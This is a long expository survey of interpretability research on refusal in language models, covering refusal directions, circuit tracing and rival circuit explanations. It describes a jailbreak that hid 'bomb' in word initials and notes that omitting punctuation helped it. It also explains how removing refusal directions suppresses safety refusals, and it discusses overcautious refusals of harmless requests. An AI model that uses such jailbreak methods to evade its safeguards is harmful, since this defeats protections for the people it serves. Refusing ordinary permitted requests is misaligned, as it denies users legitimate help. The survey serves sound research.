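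Subject matter doesn't seem to explain the grouping, because every category covered many topics. Joad and colleagues also rewrote the requests behind some directions to keep their topic but call for a different kind of refusal. When they turned safety requests into requests beyond the model's abilities, the direction rebuilt from them produced refusals citing those limits in 26 of 50 cases, up from 6. Two of the six kinds of rewriting had no such effect, so topic and reason for refusal are only partly separated.

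Although these directions point at different angles, adding almost any of them strongly enough made the models refuse nearly every request, harmful or not. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left the refusal rate at about 50%, the rate the test set was designed to have.

The similarity is also partly a ceiling effect. Once a model refuses every request, no direction can make it refuse more, so all effective directions look the same. At a lower strength, Gemma refused every harmless request when steered along the directions for crime or hate speech, but only 47% along the direction for incomplete requests. Joad and colleagues say that the directions' curves differ at moderate strength and converge at high strength, which gives the near-identical results.

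The directions also changed the style of refusal. When Gemma was asked how to steal money from an old lady, steering along the direction for incomplete requests made it reply that it didn't understand. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it reply that it was an AI without feelings. All of Gemma's refusals under this second direction cited the model's nature or limits, but those of Llama and Qwen most often cited safety. A model that claims not to understand a clear question may be in the state that normally results from missing information. If so, the direction for incomplete requests acts on a cause of *r* as well as, or instead of, *r* itself.

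When Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in most of the non-safety categories. Llama and Qwen refused fewer of the incomplete requests, at 11% and 15% respectively. Those two figures are harder to interpret because the test requests were ones that Gemma had originally refused, and the other models may have answered some of them even without the intervention. Joad and colleagues infer that non-safety refusals involve components that the safety direction does not capture.

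That may be right, but a single refusal state could produce much the same pattern. Suppose that the activation for each category is the sum of a shared refusal part **r** and a part **c** specific to the reason for refusing, and that all these parts have length 1 and are at right angles. The cosine between the directions for two categories is then

(**r** + **c**₁)·(**r** + **c**₂) / (√2 × √2) = 1/2

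which is in the middle of the range they call typical. Adding either direction adds some of **r**, so the model refuses, and some of **c**₁ or **c**₂, which could account for the style. Removing the first direction from an activation of its own category leaves nothing. Removing it from an activation of the second category leaves

½**r** − ½**c**₁ + **c**₂

so half of the shared part survives, and that might be enough for a refusal some of the time.

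This account is too simple to explain all the results. The directions for general safety and incomplete requests have a cosine of 0.13, so their specific parts would have to be much larger than their shared part. The account also predicts that removing a category's direction ends refusals in that category. In Gemma, removing any single category's direction left the great majority of refusals in place, even though adding the same direction made the model refuse almost everything. Either these directions miss the part that matters when Gemma refuses without intervention, or Gemma has other ways to refuse.

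Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the categories have in common. For each category, they ranked the dictionary's 16,384 entries by how much more often each was active on refused requests than on answered ones. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 of the top 1,000 entries were shared by all eleven categories. The rest were specific to one or a few categories. Adding the directions of just the top ten entries also increased refusals in most cases, while random entries had much weaker effects.

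They interpret the shared entries as a core that all refusals reuse. The overlap is impressive, but most of the categories were compared with the same pool of harmless requests. An entry could appear on every list merely by being inactive on those requests and active on most others. The labels add to the uncertainty. One shared entry received a label about messages that harm the public when the examples came from all the datasets, and a label about unsupported formats when they came from requests beyond the model's abilities. This pattern could come from an entry for declining in general, since its strongest examples would change with the data, or from an entry with no clear meaning.

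### Declining on instruction

The small causal model includes an instruction to decline as a cause of refusal, which Joad and colleagues' categories leave out. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared safety refusal with this kind of refusal in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion. They call the second kind general refusal, although they mostly tested it with an instruction to refuse every request.

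They defined the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably control it. Let S_add(*k*) be the share of replies that show the behaviour after steering with *k* dimensions, and S_abl(*k*) the share that no longer show it after removing them. In both cases, only coherent replies count as successes. A behaviour has dimensionality *t* if both scores rise or stay level until *k* reaches *t*, and gain little afterwards. A direction therefore counts only if it passes both the test of sufficiency (adding it) and the test of necessity (removing it).

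One dimension was enough to control safety refusal. Different extraction methods produced distinct directions that controlled it about equally well, consistent with the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found. Even five dimensions failed to control general refusal. In Llama, adding more dimensions stopped helping after about three, and removing them was ineffective in every setting. In Qwen, removing them did change refusals but also made the replies less coherent, which suggests that those dimensions also had other functions.

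Wang and colleagues also removed the safety dimensions from models instructed to refuse everything. This had little effect on refusals, although removing the same dimensions from models without that instruction suppressed refusals of harmful requests. They conclude that the two kinds of refusal occupy distinct structures in activation space.

The negative result for general refusal is less secure than the positive one for safety refusal, because Wang and colleagues used different methods to find the dimensions. For safety refusal, they compared activations at the end of harmful and harmless requests, before any reply. For general refusal, they compared activations at the end of texts that already contained a refusal or a helpful answer. A state at that point might represent that the text contains a refusal, as it would if the model were summarising a news story about a witness who declined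 to testify, and need not be the state that made the model decline. General refusal could still have a simple realiser that this comparison missed. The failure of five dimensions also doesn't imply that six or ten would work.

The finding that the safety dimensions don't control instructed refusals is stronger, because those dimensions had already proved effective elsewhere. But the instruction stays in the prompt while the experimenter removes the dimensions, so the model may be able to rebuild its refusal state from the instruction.

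### Control, realisation and concepts

Arditi and colleagues found one direction for refusal, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, and Wang and colleagues found one dimension for safety refusal but no set of five dimensions that was adequate for general refusal. These studies seem to disagree about whether refusal is simple, but much of the disagreement disappears when we separate three claims: that refusal is easy to control, that it has a unique realiser, and that it is a single concept for the model.

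There is good evidence for easy control, at least of safety refusal in the models tested, and particularly for causing refusals. But easy control is weak evidence for the other two claims. A model could have one state for harmful requests and a separate one for requests beyond its abilities, both of which raise the score of the word "Sorry". A direction that acts directly on that score would easily control both kinds of refusal, even though the model has two refusal states and perhaps two concepts.

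Conversely, the large number of effective directions doesn't show that there are many realisers. In the two-neuron network, nearly any direction close enough to the first neuron works, but the network still has only one refusal state. By Lewis's rule, "the refusal direction" names nothing in this network because several directions pass the same tests, but "the refusal state" names something because only the first neuron changes when a harmful request comes in. Steering doesn't test this half of the role, which specifies what normally *causes* the state.

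Interchange interventions include that half, because they insert only values that some request has produced. Suppose the experimenter takes the value along a direction from a harmful request and inserts it into a harmless one. Along (1, 0), the total becomes 2 and the network refuses. Along (0, 1), the total stays at 0. Along (0.96, −0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), it reaches 1.31 and 0.69, so the network answers, although both directions passed the tests of adding and removing. This leaves fewer candidate directions, but still more than one. The diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) also gives a total of 2 and passes, because it is the direction that the later layers read.

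Whether refusal is a single concept for the model depends on what different refusals share. A large steering effect is weak evidence for a single concept, because almost any sufficiently strong push towards declining will produce refusals across many kinds of request. A more informative test is whether removing an internal state that ends one kind of refusal also ends the others, and so far it mostly hasn't.

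### One role or several

The results for the safety direction are also evidence about which role it fills, because each of three possible roles would lead to different results. The direction could fill the role of the harm state *h*, the general refusal state *r*, or a state *s* between *h* and the reply. State *s* would make the model decline because a request is harmful, while instructions and missing information would lead to refusal by another path.

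| Candidate role | Instructed refusals after removing it | Judgement of harm after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm state *h* | Continue | Changes |
| General refusal state *r* | Stop | Stays the same |
| Safety-refusal state *s* | Continue | Stays the same |
| Results for the safety direction | Mostly continue | Mostly stays the same |

The last row combines results from Wang and colleagues with results from Zhao and colleagues, who used different models and somewhat different directions, so the match with *s* is at most suggestive. Still, it favours the view that the best-known refusal direction is specific to safety refusal. The original comparison of harmful with harmless requests could hardly have shown this, because it included no refusals for reasons other than safety.

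Different kinds of refusal may still share a later stage of processing. Every refusal has to end in a reply that withholds what the user asked for, and the shared dictionary entries are some evidence of a common part. On present evidence, it is most plausible that several partly separate states, reflecting different reasons for refusing, feed into a shared part near the output. But if the shared part only selects words such as "I can't", it realises only a limited role, closer to starting a certain kind of sentence than to deciding not to help.

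It is also unclear how far "refusal", an ordinary word used to describe the role, refers to one thing. Declining to help with a burglary is a choice, whereas saying that one can't hear a recording reports an inability. In Joad and colleagues' study, three authors labelled replies to 450 requests as refusals or not, and disagreed about roughly 11% of them. In one disputed case, a user asked where to take a friend to dinner and the model asked what food the friend liked. In another, the model said that it couldn't give specific advice about bed bugs and then offered general information. If questions like the one about dinner count as refusals, a state that detects missing information is much more plausibly part of the refusal mechanism.

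An investigator can define one broad role or several narrow ones, but that choice doesn't determine which states fill them. To find out, the investigator could record a candidate state while a model refuses for one reason, then insert it while the model processes an ordinary request, such as one for a cake recipe. If the state came from an instructed refusal and belonged to general *r*, the model should refuse without calling cakes harmful or claiming not to understand the question. If what the model said depended on which kind of refusal the state came from, the state would carry the reason for refusing as well as the decision, and the narrower roles would describe it better.

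## Case studies that trace whole circuits

A feature's causal role includes its causes and its effects, and most methods test these separately. Recordings and probes test what activates the feature, while steering and ablation test what it does. Circuit tracing follows the connections into and out of the feature, so it also covers the steps between the input and the output. This can expose a feature that passes the other tests for the wrong reason, such as a "dog detector" that only responds to fur.

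In 2020 a team at OpenAI read the weights of an image classifier and worked out how it recognises dogs' heads. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how a chat model refuses requests, using an approximate copy of the model with parts that are easier to label.

### The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) followed one group of its neurons through four layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer, so those with positive weights excite it and those with negative weights inhibit it. The weights also depend on position, so they show where in the picture the earlier neuron has to respond.

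The circuit works in three steps:

1. Some neurons respond to parts of a dog's head arranged as in a head facing left, and others respond to the mirror image. The network keeps these two pathways apart for three layers.
2. At each layer, the two pathways inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between them.
3. Neurons in the last layer of the circuit receive positive weights from both pathways, so they respond to heads facing either way.

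The positions of the weights fit this account. For example, neurons for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side. In the last step, the weights from the two pathways extend from the centre in different directions, so a snout can end up at the same point whichever way the dog faces.

A toy version shows what the inhibition achieves. Let *l* be the evidence for a left-facing head and *r* the evidence for a right-facing one, and let

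L = ReLU(l − r), R = ReLU(r − l), D = L + R

A clear left-facing head might give l = 3 and r = 1, so L is 2, R is 0 and D is 2. Its mirror image also gives a D of 2. A jumble of eyes, fur and snouts that fits both arrangements equally well might give l = 2 and r = 2, so D is 0. A detector that only added up dog parts would give 4 in all three cases. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the network hadn't learned to detect such a jumble, since they thought it could easily have done so.

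Photographs alone could hardly have settled this, because the parts of a real dog's head are nearly always in the right places. But the real circuit is less tidy than the toy version, because parts of the head also influence the final detectors more directly, without going through the left and right pathways. A jumbled head might therefore still partly activate them. The most direct test is to edit the weights and check whether the detector changes as predicted, which Olah and colleagues left for later.

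The circuit also does only part of what a dog detector would do. These neurons shouldn't activate for a dog photographed from behind, because its head isn't visible. And they can't raise a score for "dog", because the network's categories are breeds. The head detector is better described as one of several states that help the network recognise dogs and tell breeds apart.

### Cars in dog neurons

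The same network has a neuron in one of its middle layers that detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of the area it covers and car windows at the top. But in the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues interpret this as superposition, which saves neurons if dogs and cars rarely appear together.

Suppose that two neurons in this next layer have the activations (3, 2) for a dog and (1, 1) for a car. Both respond more strongly to dogs, so a method that gives each neuron its single best label would call both of them dog detectors. But a faint dog and a clear car could produce the same activation in the first neuron. The layer after that can still separate the two by using both neurons:

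| Weights | Dog (3, 2) | Car (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| (−2, 3) | 0 | 1 |

In this example, the claim "this neuron is a dog detector" is false if it means that the neuron is active only for dogs, although the same claim about the direction (1, −1) is true, at least for dogs and cars. Ablating the first neuron would change the dog's activation to (0, 2), which scores 6 on the weights for cars, so the network might start to label dogs as cars. From this result, an experimenter could correctly conclude that the neuron matters for recognising dogs and still be wrong about what it represents.

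Other neurons mix concepts with even less in common. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked that it responds to whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, not to some subtle property that cats and cars share. Such neurons make circuits much harder to trace, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could represent any of 25 relations between concepts.

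The case for superposition here comes from the order of the layers. The network has a neuron for cars alone one layer before the neurons that mix cars with dogs, so it must have combined the two after separating them. If it had never separated them, the mixed neurons might only mean that it can't tell cars from dogs very well. Whether it combined them to save neurons is more speculative.

### Seven tests for a feature

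Olah and colleagues tested their method most thoroughly on neurons that detect curves, which are easy to draw. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at one angle, and together the neurons cover all angles. The researchers used seven kinds of evidence, which they recommend as a general toolkit. The last column of the table shows how these apply to the dog-head detector.

| Test | Part of the causal role | Result for curves | Result for dog heads |
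|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation: adjust an image until the neuron responds strongly | Possible causes | Images of curves | An impossible but recognisable dog head |
| Dataset examples: collect photographs that activate the neuron | Typical causes | Curves at the expected angle, and poorer curves at lower activations | Dog heads |
| Synthetic examples: draw pictures that vary one property | Which properties of the cause matter | Strong response to curves, not to straight lines or sharp corners | Suggested, using a 3D model of a dog |
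| Joint tuning: rotate a picture and watch related neurons | How the cause differs from its neighbours | As one neuron falls silent, the next responds | – |
| Implementation: read the weights into the neuron | The route from cause to state | A recognisable method for detecting curves | Two pathways, inhibition and union |
| Use: read the weights out of the neuron | Effects | Feeds neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces | Left and right detectors feed the union |
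| Handwritten circuit: set the weights by hand | Whether the described route is enough | Behaves much like the original | – |

Four of the seven tests concern causes and only one concerns effects. This balance suits a detector, but a refusal state would need a different one. None of the tests removes the neuron to see what the network loses. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use a shorter list: a feature should respond to its concept, respond most strongly only to that concept, and change the output when amplified. These criteria cover what activates the feature and how it affects the output, but not the steps in between, which provide most of the evidence for the dog-head circuit.

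*Curve Detectors*, a longer study of the same neurons, shows how much work it can take to check one label. Many of the photographs that activated one neuron most strongly were of clocks, so anyone who looked only at those might have called it a clock detector. Nick Cammarata, one of the authors, sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Strong activations nearly always went with curves, but they were rare. Curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the neuron's average activation.

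Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They found these curves by visualising what had excited the neuron in each image. Their explanation is plausible, but it is not entirely independent of the neuron's label, because the neuron gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors and a picture of its inputs will tend to contain curves. The drawn examples are better evidence because the experimenter knows exactly what they contain. They also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes in a curve could move the activation by several standard deviations.

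### When feature visualisations mislead

Olah and colleagues say that feature visualisation establishes a causal link between the image and the neuron's response, because everything in the image is there to make the neuron respond. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that this link may be unrelated to how the neuron responds to photographs.

They first built networks designed to deceive. Take a unit *F* that responds to feathers and a unit *D* that responds to doughnuts, and add a small classifier *E* that gives 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that arise during feature visualisation. With a large constant *k*, the deceptive unit *A* is

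B = ReLU(D − kE), C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C

If *k* is 100, a photograph of a feather with F = 8, D = 1 and E = 1 gives B = 0 and C = 8, so A responds to the feather. For an artificial image, E is 0, which makes C 0 and A equal to D. The visualisation of A therefore shows a doughnut, although A ignores doughnuts in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues altered every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 in this way, and accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they gave all 512 units in one layer of a different network almost the same visualisation, without any loss of accuracy.

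Such tricks might concern someone auditing another company's network, but nobody had tampered with InceptionV1, the network that contains the dog-head circuit. Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested the ordinary InceptionV1 too. They made a visualisation for each category and compared the activations it produced in each layer with those produced by photographs. A score of 1 meant they were as similar as the activations for two photographs from the same category, and 0 meant they were as similar as those for two photographs from different categories. The score was close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

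This matters particularly for circuit tracing, which traces the route from the input to a unit, because a visualisation can activate the right unit by a route other than the normal one. But the test covered only units in the last layer, and visualisations of an inner unit such as the dog-head detector might follow the normal route more closely.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing only which inputs activate a unit most and least doesn't guarantee better predictions of its activations on other inputs than always guessing the midpoint. For example, two units might both respond most to the same picture of a poodle, while one also responds to every other dog and the other to nothing else. The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that visualisations usually mislead. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations, always alongside photographs, to suggest hypotheses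 but not to confirm them. They also cite work from 2024 in which researchers manipulated which natural images activate a unit most, so photographs aren't completely reliable either.

The causes in a Ramsey sentence are *typical* causes, so artificial images are not strong evidence about a dog detector's role. The main evidence for the dog-head detector is the photographs and the weights. But the evidence from the weights depends indirectly on visualisation, because the weights can only be read as a circuit once the earlier neurons have labels.

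### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A chat model's neurons are mostly polysemantic, so reading the weights between them would reveal little. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, instead trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reproducing the activations it reads, it reads the residual stream and predicts what the MLPs will add to it:

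**a**^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ **x**^ℓ)

**ŷ**^ℓ = W_dec^{1→ℓ} **a**¹ + … + W_dec^{ℓ→ℓ} **a**^ℓ

Here **x**^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, **a**^ℓ lists the strengths of that layer's features, and **ŷ**^ℓ is the predicted output of the MLP. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. A feature can contribute to the MLP output at its own layer and at every later one.

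The replacement model is the original model with these features in place of its MLPs. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, with about 235 active on each token. Its reconstruction error was still 21.7%. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing amounts back as "error nodes" and copy the attention patterns from the original model. These changes guarantee exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

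An attribution graph shows how the active features influence one another and the next token. The strength of the connection from feature *s* to feature *t* is

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

where a_s is the strength of *s* on this prompt and w_{s→t} is the weight between the two. The connections into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. Suppose that a "harmful request" feature has a threshold of 2.5. A feature for dangerous chemicals is at 4 with a weight of 0.5, and a feature for requests from a user is at 3 with a weight of 0.3. The total is 2 + 0.9 = 2.9, so the harmful-request feature is active. Without the feature for chemicals, the total would be 0.9 and it would be silent.

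A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Software removes the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the explanation. The researchers then label the remaining features based on the texts that activate them, and group similar features by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so researchers treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by changing features there. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives a simple example. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answered "Austin", and the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer became "Sacramento". This is close to an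 interchange intervention, except that the researchers also adjusted the strengths. The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Beckmann and Queloz regard such parallel mechanisms as one of the main differences between language models and people.

### From a dangerous mixture to a refusal

Claude will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but refuses to write one for using them together, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. To refuse for this reason, the model has to combine two words that are harmless separately. In the graph, features for the two chemicals activate features for the dangers of mixing them. These activate "harmful request" features, which activate "refusal" features, which make the model begin its reply with "I", as in "I apologize".

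The researchers then suppressed groups of features in the original model and recorded the replies, as *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports:

| Features suppressed | Reply |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | Writes the advertisement, and eventually adds a warning |
| Harmful request | Writes something like a public safety announcement |
| Dialogue between a user and an assistant | Opens with a warning not to mix the two |

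The second result is the most informative about the harm state *h*. The suppression apparently removed only the classification of the request as harmful and left the representation of the mixture as dangerous intact. If a single state had carried all the model's information about harm, suppressing it should have produced an ordinary advertisement. The danger representation and the harmful-request classification both fit the short description of *h* in the Ramsey sentence, since harmful requests cause them and they cause refusal, but they can be told apart in the graph because one comes before the other.

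The same result also shows how hard it is to decide whether a refusal has disappeared. A safety announcement doesn't contain the words "I can't help", but it also isn't the advertisement the user asked for.

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the chain extends beyond the bleach example by examining the weights between features independently of any prompt. Features for specific harms, such as assassination and blackmail, fed into a general harmful-request feature, and refusal features lay further downstream. The team also made graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when Claude refused. These features fell loosely into several groups, which fits better with the cones of refusal directions found in other models than with a single refusal direction.

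The features for specific harms were mostly active in ordinary text, while the general ones were mostly active in conversations where a user asked for something harmful. Dictionaries trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about many kinds of harm during pretraining, and that later training connects them to a general state that leads to refusal. The evidence is indirect, because they did not compare the circuit before and after that training.

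A partly successful jailbreak tests what the harm state responds to. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words and asked how to make one. Claude worked out the word, began to comply, and refused only after a full sentence. According to the graph, it had assembled the word from separate letters without activating the features for a request to make a bomb. Artificially activating one of these features made Claude refuse at once. Activating features for bombs in general, at any strength, raised the chance of an immediate refusal to only about 6%. The harm state therefore seems to depend on what the user is asking for, not just on an alarming topic.

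The delay before the refusal is also what one would expect if something else can block the effects of a refusal state. When Claude had just written that it was explaining how to make a bomb, the relevant features were at about 80% of their strength in an ordinary refusal, but the chance that it would refuse was only about 5%. One word later, it backed out in about 30% of cases. Once it had named the first ingredient, it nearly always kept listing ingredients to the end of the sentence or clause. Asking it to leave out punctuation made the jailbreak somewhat more effective.

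### Declining questions about unknown people

Claude also declines to answer when it lacks the information, but through a different mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented name, plays, and Claude responded that it couldn't find a record of such a person. The graph contained a group of "can't answer" features. These were excited directly by features for unfamiliar names and by features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant, so declining seems to be the default. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known answer" features inhibited the "can't answer" features and the model answered.

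According to the Ramsey sentence for refusal, missing information typically causes *r*. That remains true here in the sense that the model declines when the information is missing and answers when it isn't. But in the circuit, refusal is on by default and a signal for available information switches it off, so no signal for missing information has to switch it on. Either arrangement could fill the same role, and behaviour alone would not have distinguished them.

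The experimenters changed each group of features in the original model. Without these changes, the model had a 99.7% probability of starting to decline the Batkin question and a 99.9% probability of answering "Basketball" to the Jordan question.

| Group of features | Batkin question | Jordan question |
|---|---|---|
| Can't answer | Suppressed: "Chess" most likely, at 39% | Boosted: starts to decline, 54%; "Basketball", 34% |
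| Known answer | Boosted: "Chess", 51%; starts to decline, 9% | Suppressed: an opening bracket, 91%, which can lead to words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Unknown name | Suppressed: "Chess", 88%; starts to decline, 1% | Boosted: "Basketball", 99% |

Five of the six results fit the circuit reasonably well. In the last, boosting the features for unknown names should have excited the "can't answer" features and made the model decline, but it didn't. Jordan's name may activate the "known answer" features strongly enough to prevent this. However, the changes were also very large, at 5 to 20 times the features' normal strength, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

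The circuit helps to explain a kind of hallucination. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave a famous one that he hadn't written. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The features seem to have misrepresented the answer as known, much as a dog detector can misrepresent a wolf as a dog, but they may be mislabelled. If they represent familiar names instead of known answers, they were accurate in this case, and the error was in treating a familiar name as a sign that the model could answer the question. The best way to distinguish these interpretations would be to ask more questions about familiar people whose details the model hasn't learned, since the Karpathy question is only one example.

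### Tracing in other models

Similar methods have since become available for open models. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a public library for finding such circuits and intervening on them, tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* used three prompts near the border between refusal and compliance for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The model normally answered one of them, a question about how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, but activating a feature for infectious disease could make it refuse. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) describes this line of work as tracing the features that activate the refusal direction.

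This matches the order in Claude, where features for specific harms come before those for refusal. It also illustrates how excessive caution could arise, since the infectious disease feature may identify the topic correctly but be too strongly connected to refusal.

*ADAG* (2026) reports that work on Llama 3.1 8B found a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin very like the one in Claude. It replaces hand labelling with a program that groups features by what influences them and what they influence, then describes each group. Grouping features by their causal connections is much closer to functionalism than grouping them by the texts that activate them. It also gives researchers less freedom to choose groups that suit their explanation.

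Medical diagnosis is a more demanding case. Given a pregnant patient's symptoms, Claude activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition that the prompt didn't name, and suggested asking about visual disturbances. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features, Claude suggested asking about reduced appetite, which fits another possible diagnosis. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) concludes that the model's route resembled understanding and wasn't superficial, which seems fair for this prompt. In another case, about a patient with suspected heart trouble, Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude was comparing diagnoses or just reacting to how serious one of them was.

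### Incomplete graphs and unfaithful replacements

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases, which they call existence proofs, come from that quarter. The bleach example shows that Claude can refuse through a chain of this kind, but not that it usually does. The prompts that yield clear graphs may also be the ones the model handles most simply.

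Even a successful graph leaves out parts of the computation. When Claude refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The refusal features were plainly active, but nobody could trace what had activated them. Graphs also show only active features by default. On the Jordan question, the "can't answer" features mattered because they were mostly inactive, so the researchers found their role by comparing two prompts.

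The graphs also don't explain why each token attends where it does, because they take the attention patterns from the original model. This omission mattered in the jailbreak, where the graph linked "new sentence" features at the end of the first sentence to "However", the word with which Claude began its refusal. Suppressing these features with the attention patterns held fixed made the model refuse even more directly. When the patterns could change, the same suppression made it carry on complying. The features evidently helped the model to refuse by changing where it attended, which the graph did not show.

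Labelling features also remains difficult. Ameisen and colleagues first labelled a feature as representing sums that end in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They had confused a cause with its effect. This was in arithmetic, where they could later check every case exactly, and they remark that the difficulty must be greater with dozens of shades of refusal. Grouping features helps with some of this, but a group may have no single feature that is active on every prompt. On twelve prompts that Claude completed with the word "during", no feature for saying "during" was active on all twelve.

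Finally, the replacement model can reach the same result as the original by different steps. In a replacement model with separate features for each layer, Copenhagen and Denmark features appeared to reinforce one another over several layers. The cross-layer version merged these steps, which made its graph easier to read but hid the reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues measured such differences by making the same changes in the original and replacement models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A refusal chain from the words of a request to the first word of a reply crosses many layers, so the evidence for its individual links is stronger than the evidence for the whole chain.

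The interventions on the original model partly make up for this, but they are coarse. Lindsey and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, and tried several layers before choosing the one with the largest effect. Some of the agreement between features is also automatic, because the method holds earlier layers at the values the experimenters set. They therefore relied most on changes in the model's replies, which holding those layers fixed can't explain. They also chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

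Tests of other circuits have had mixed results. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested whether six published circuits preserve the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is confined to them, and whether they contain superfluous parts. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand did well, while those found in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that small changes in the data or the search settings can produce very different circuits. The search might be unreliable, or the model might have several circuits for the same task and the search finds a different one each time.

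## Experiments that look for more than one realiser

In a tiny network, researchers can check every possible circuit to see whether more than one performs a task. They can also count how many rival explanations pass the usual tests.

### Exhaustive searches in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation of how it works has to name an algorithm, built from steps such as "and" and "or", and identify the neurons that carry out each step. Researchers look for such explanations in two ways:

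- "Where then what": find a circuit that reproduces the network's answers by itself, then work out what each of its neurons computes.
- "What then where": write down an algorithm, then look for neurons that match its variables under interchange interventions.

Méloux and colleagues found many explanations with both strategies. Starting from circuits, they found 85 that answered every input correctly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Starting from algorithms, they tried only two, but both fitted, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

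Some of these rival interpretations differ less than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit in another network trained on the same task, and some differ only in the function they assign to the output neuron. If *p* and *q* are the two neurons that feed it, the output is "not *p*" in one interpretation and "*q* and not *p*" in another.

| Inputs | *p* | *q* | Not *p* | *q* and not *p* |
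|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The interpretations agree on every input because no input makes *p* and *q* both 0. An experimenter could create that state by taking *p* from one run and *q* from another, and the network's output would then count against one interpretation. The circuit-first search used only normal runs, so it kept both.

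Interventions don't rule out every competing explanation. Four algorithms matched this second network perfectly, and in one of them either of two neurons could be the "or" step. But the four reduce to two if we ignore which value of a variable counts as 0 and which as 1, and one of those two is the other with a redundant step added. Here the disagreement is more about where the network runs the algorithm than about which algorithm it runs.

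The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Training one network on up to four functions at once reduced the number, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, but those layers were only three neurons wide, so they are more like the toy networks than a language model.

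Méloux and colleagues say that someone who wants only to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works for that purpose, but someone who wants to understand it needs stricter criteria. Preferring the simplest explanation did not leave just one. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out, or testing it against several different criteria. They also accept that there may be no single correct explanation, as in physics, where two formulations of mechanics posit different quantities but make the same predictions.

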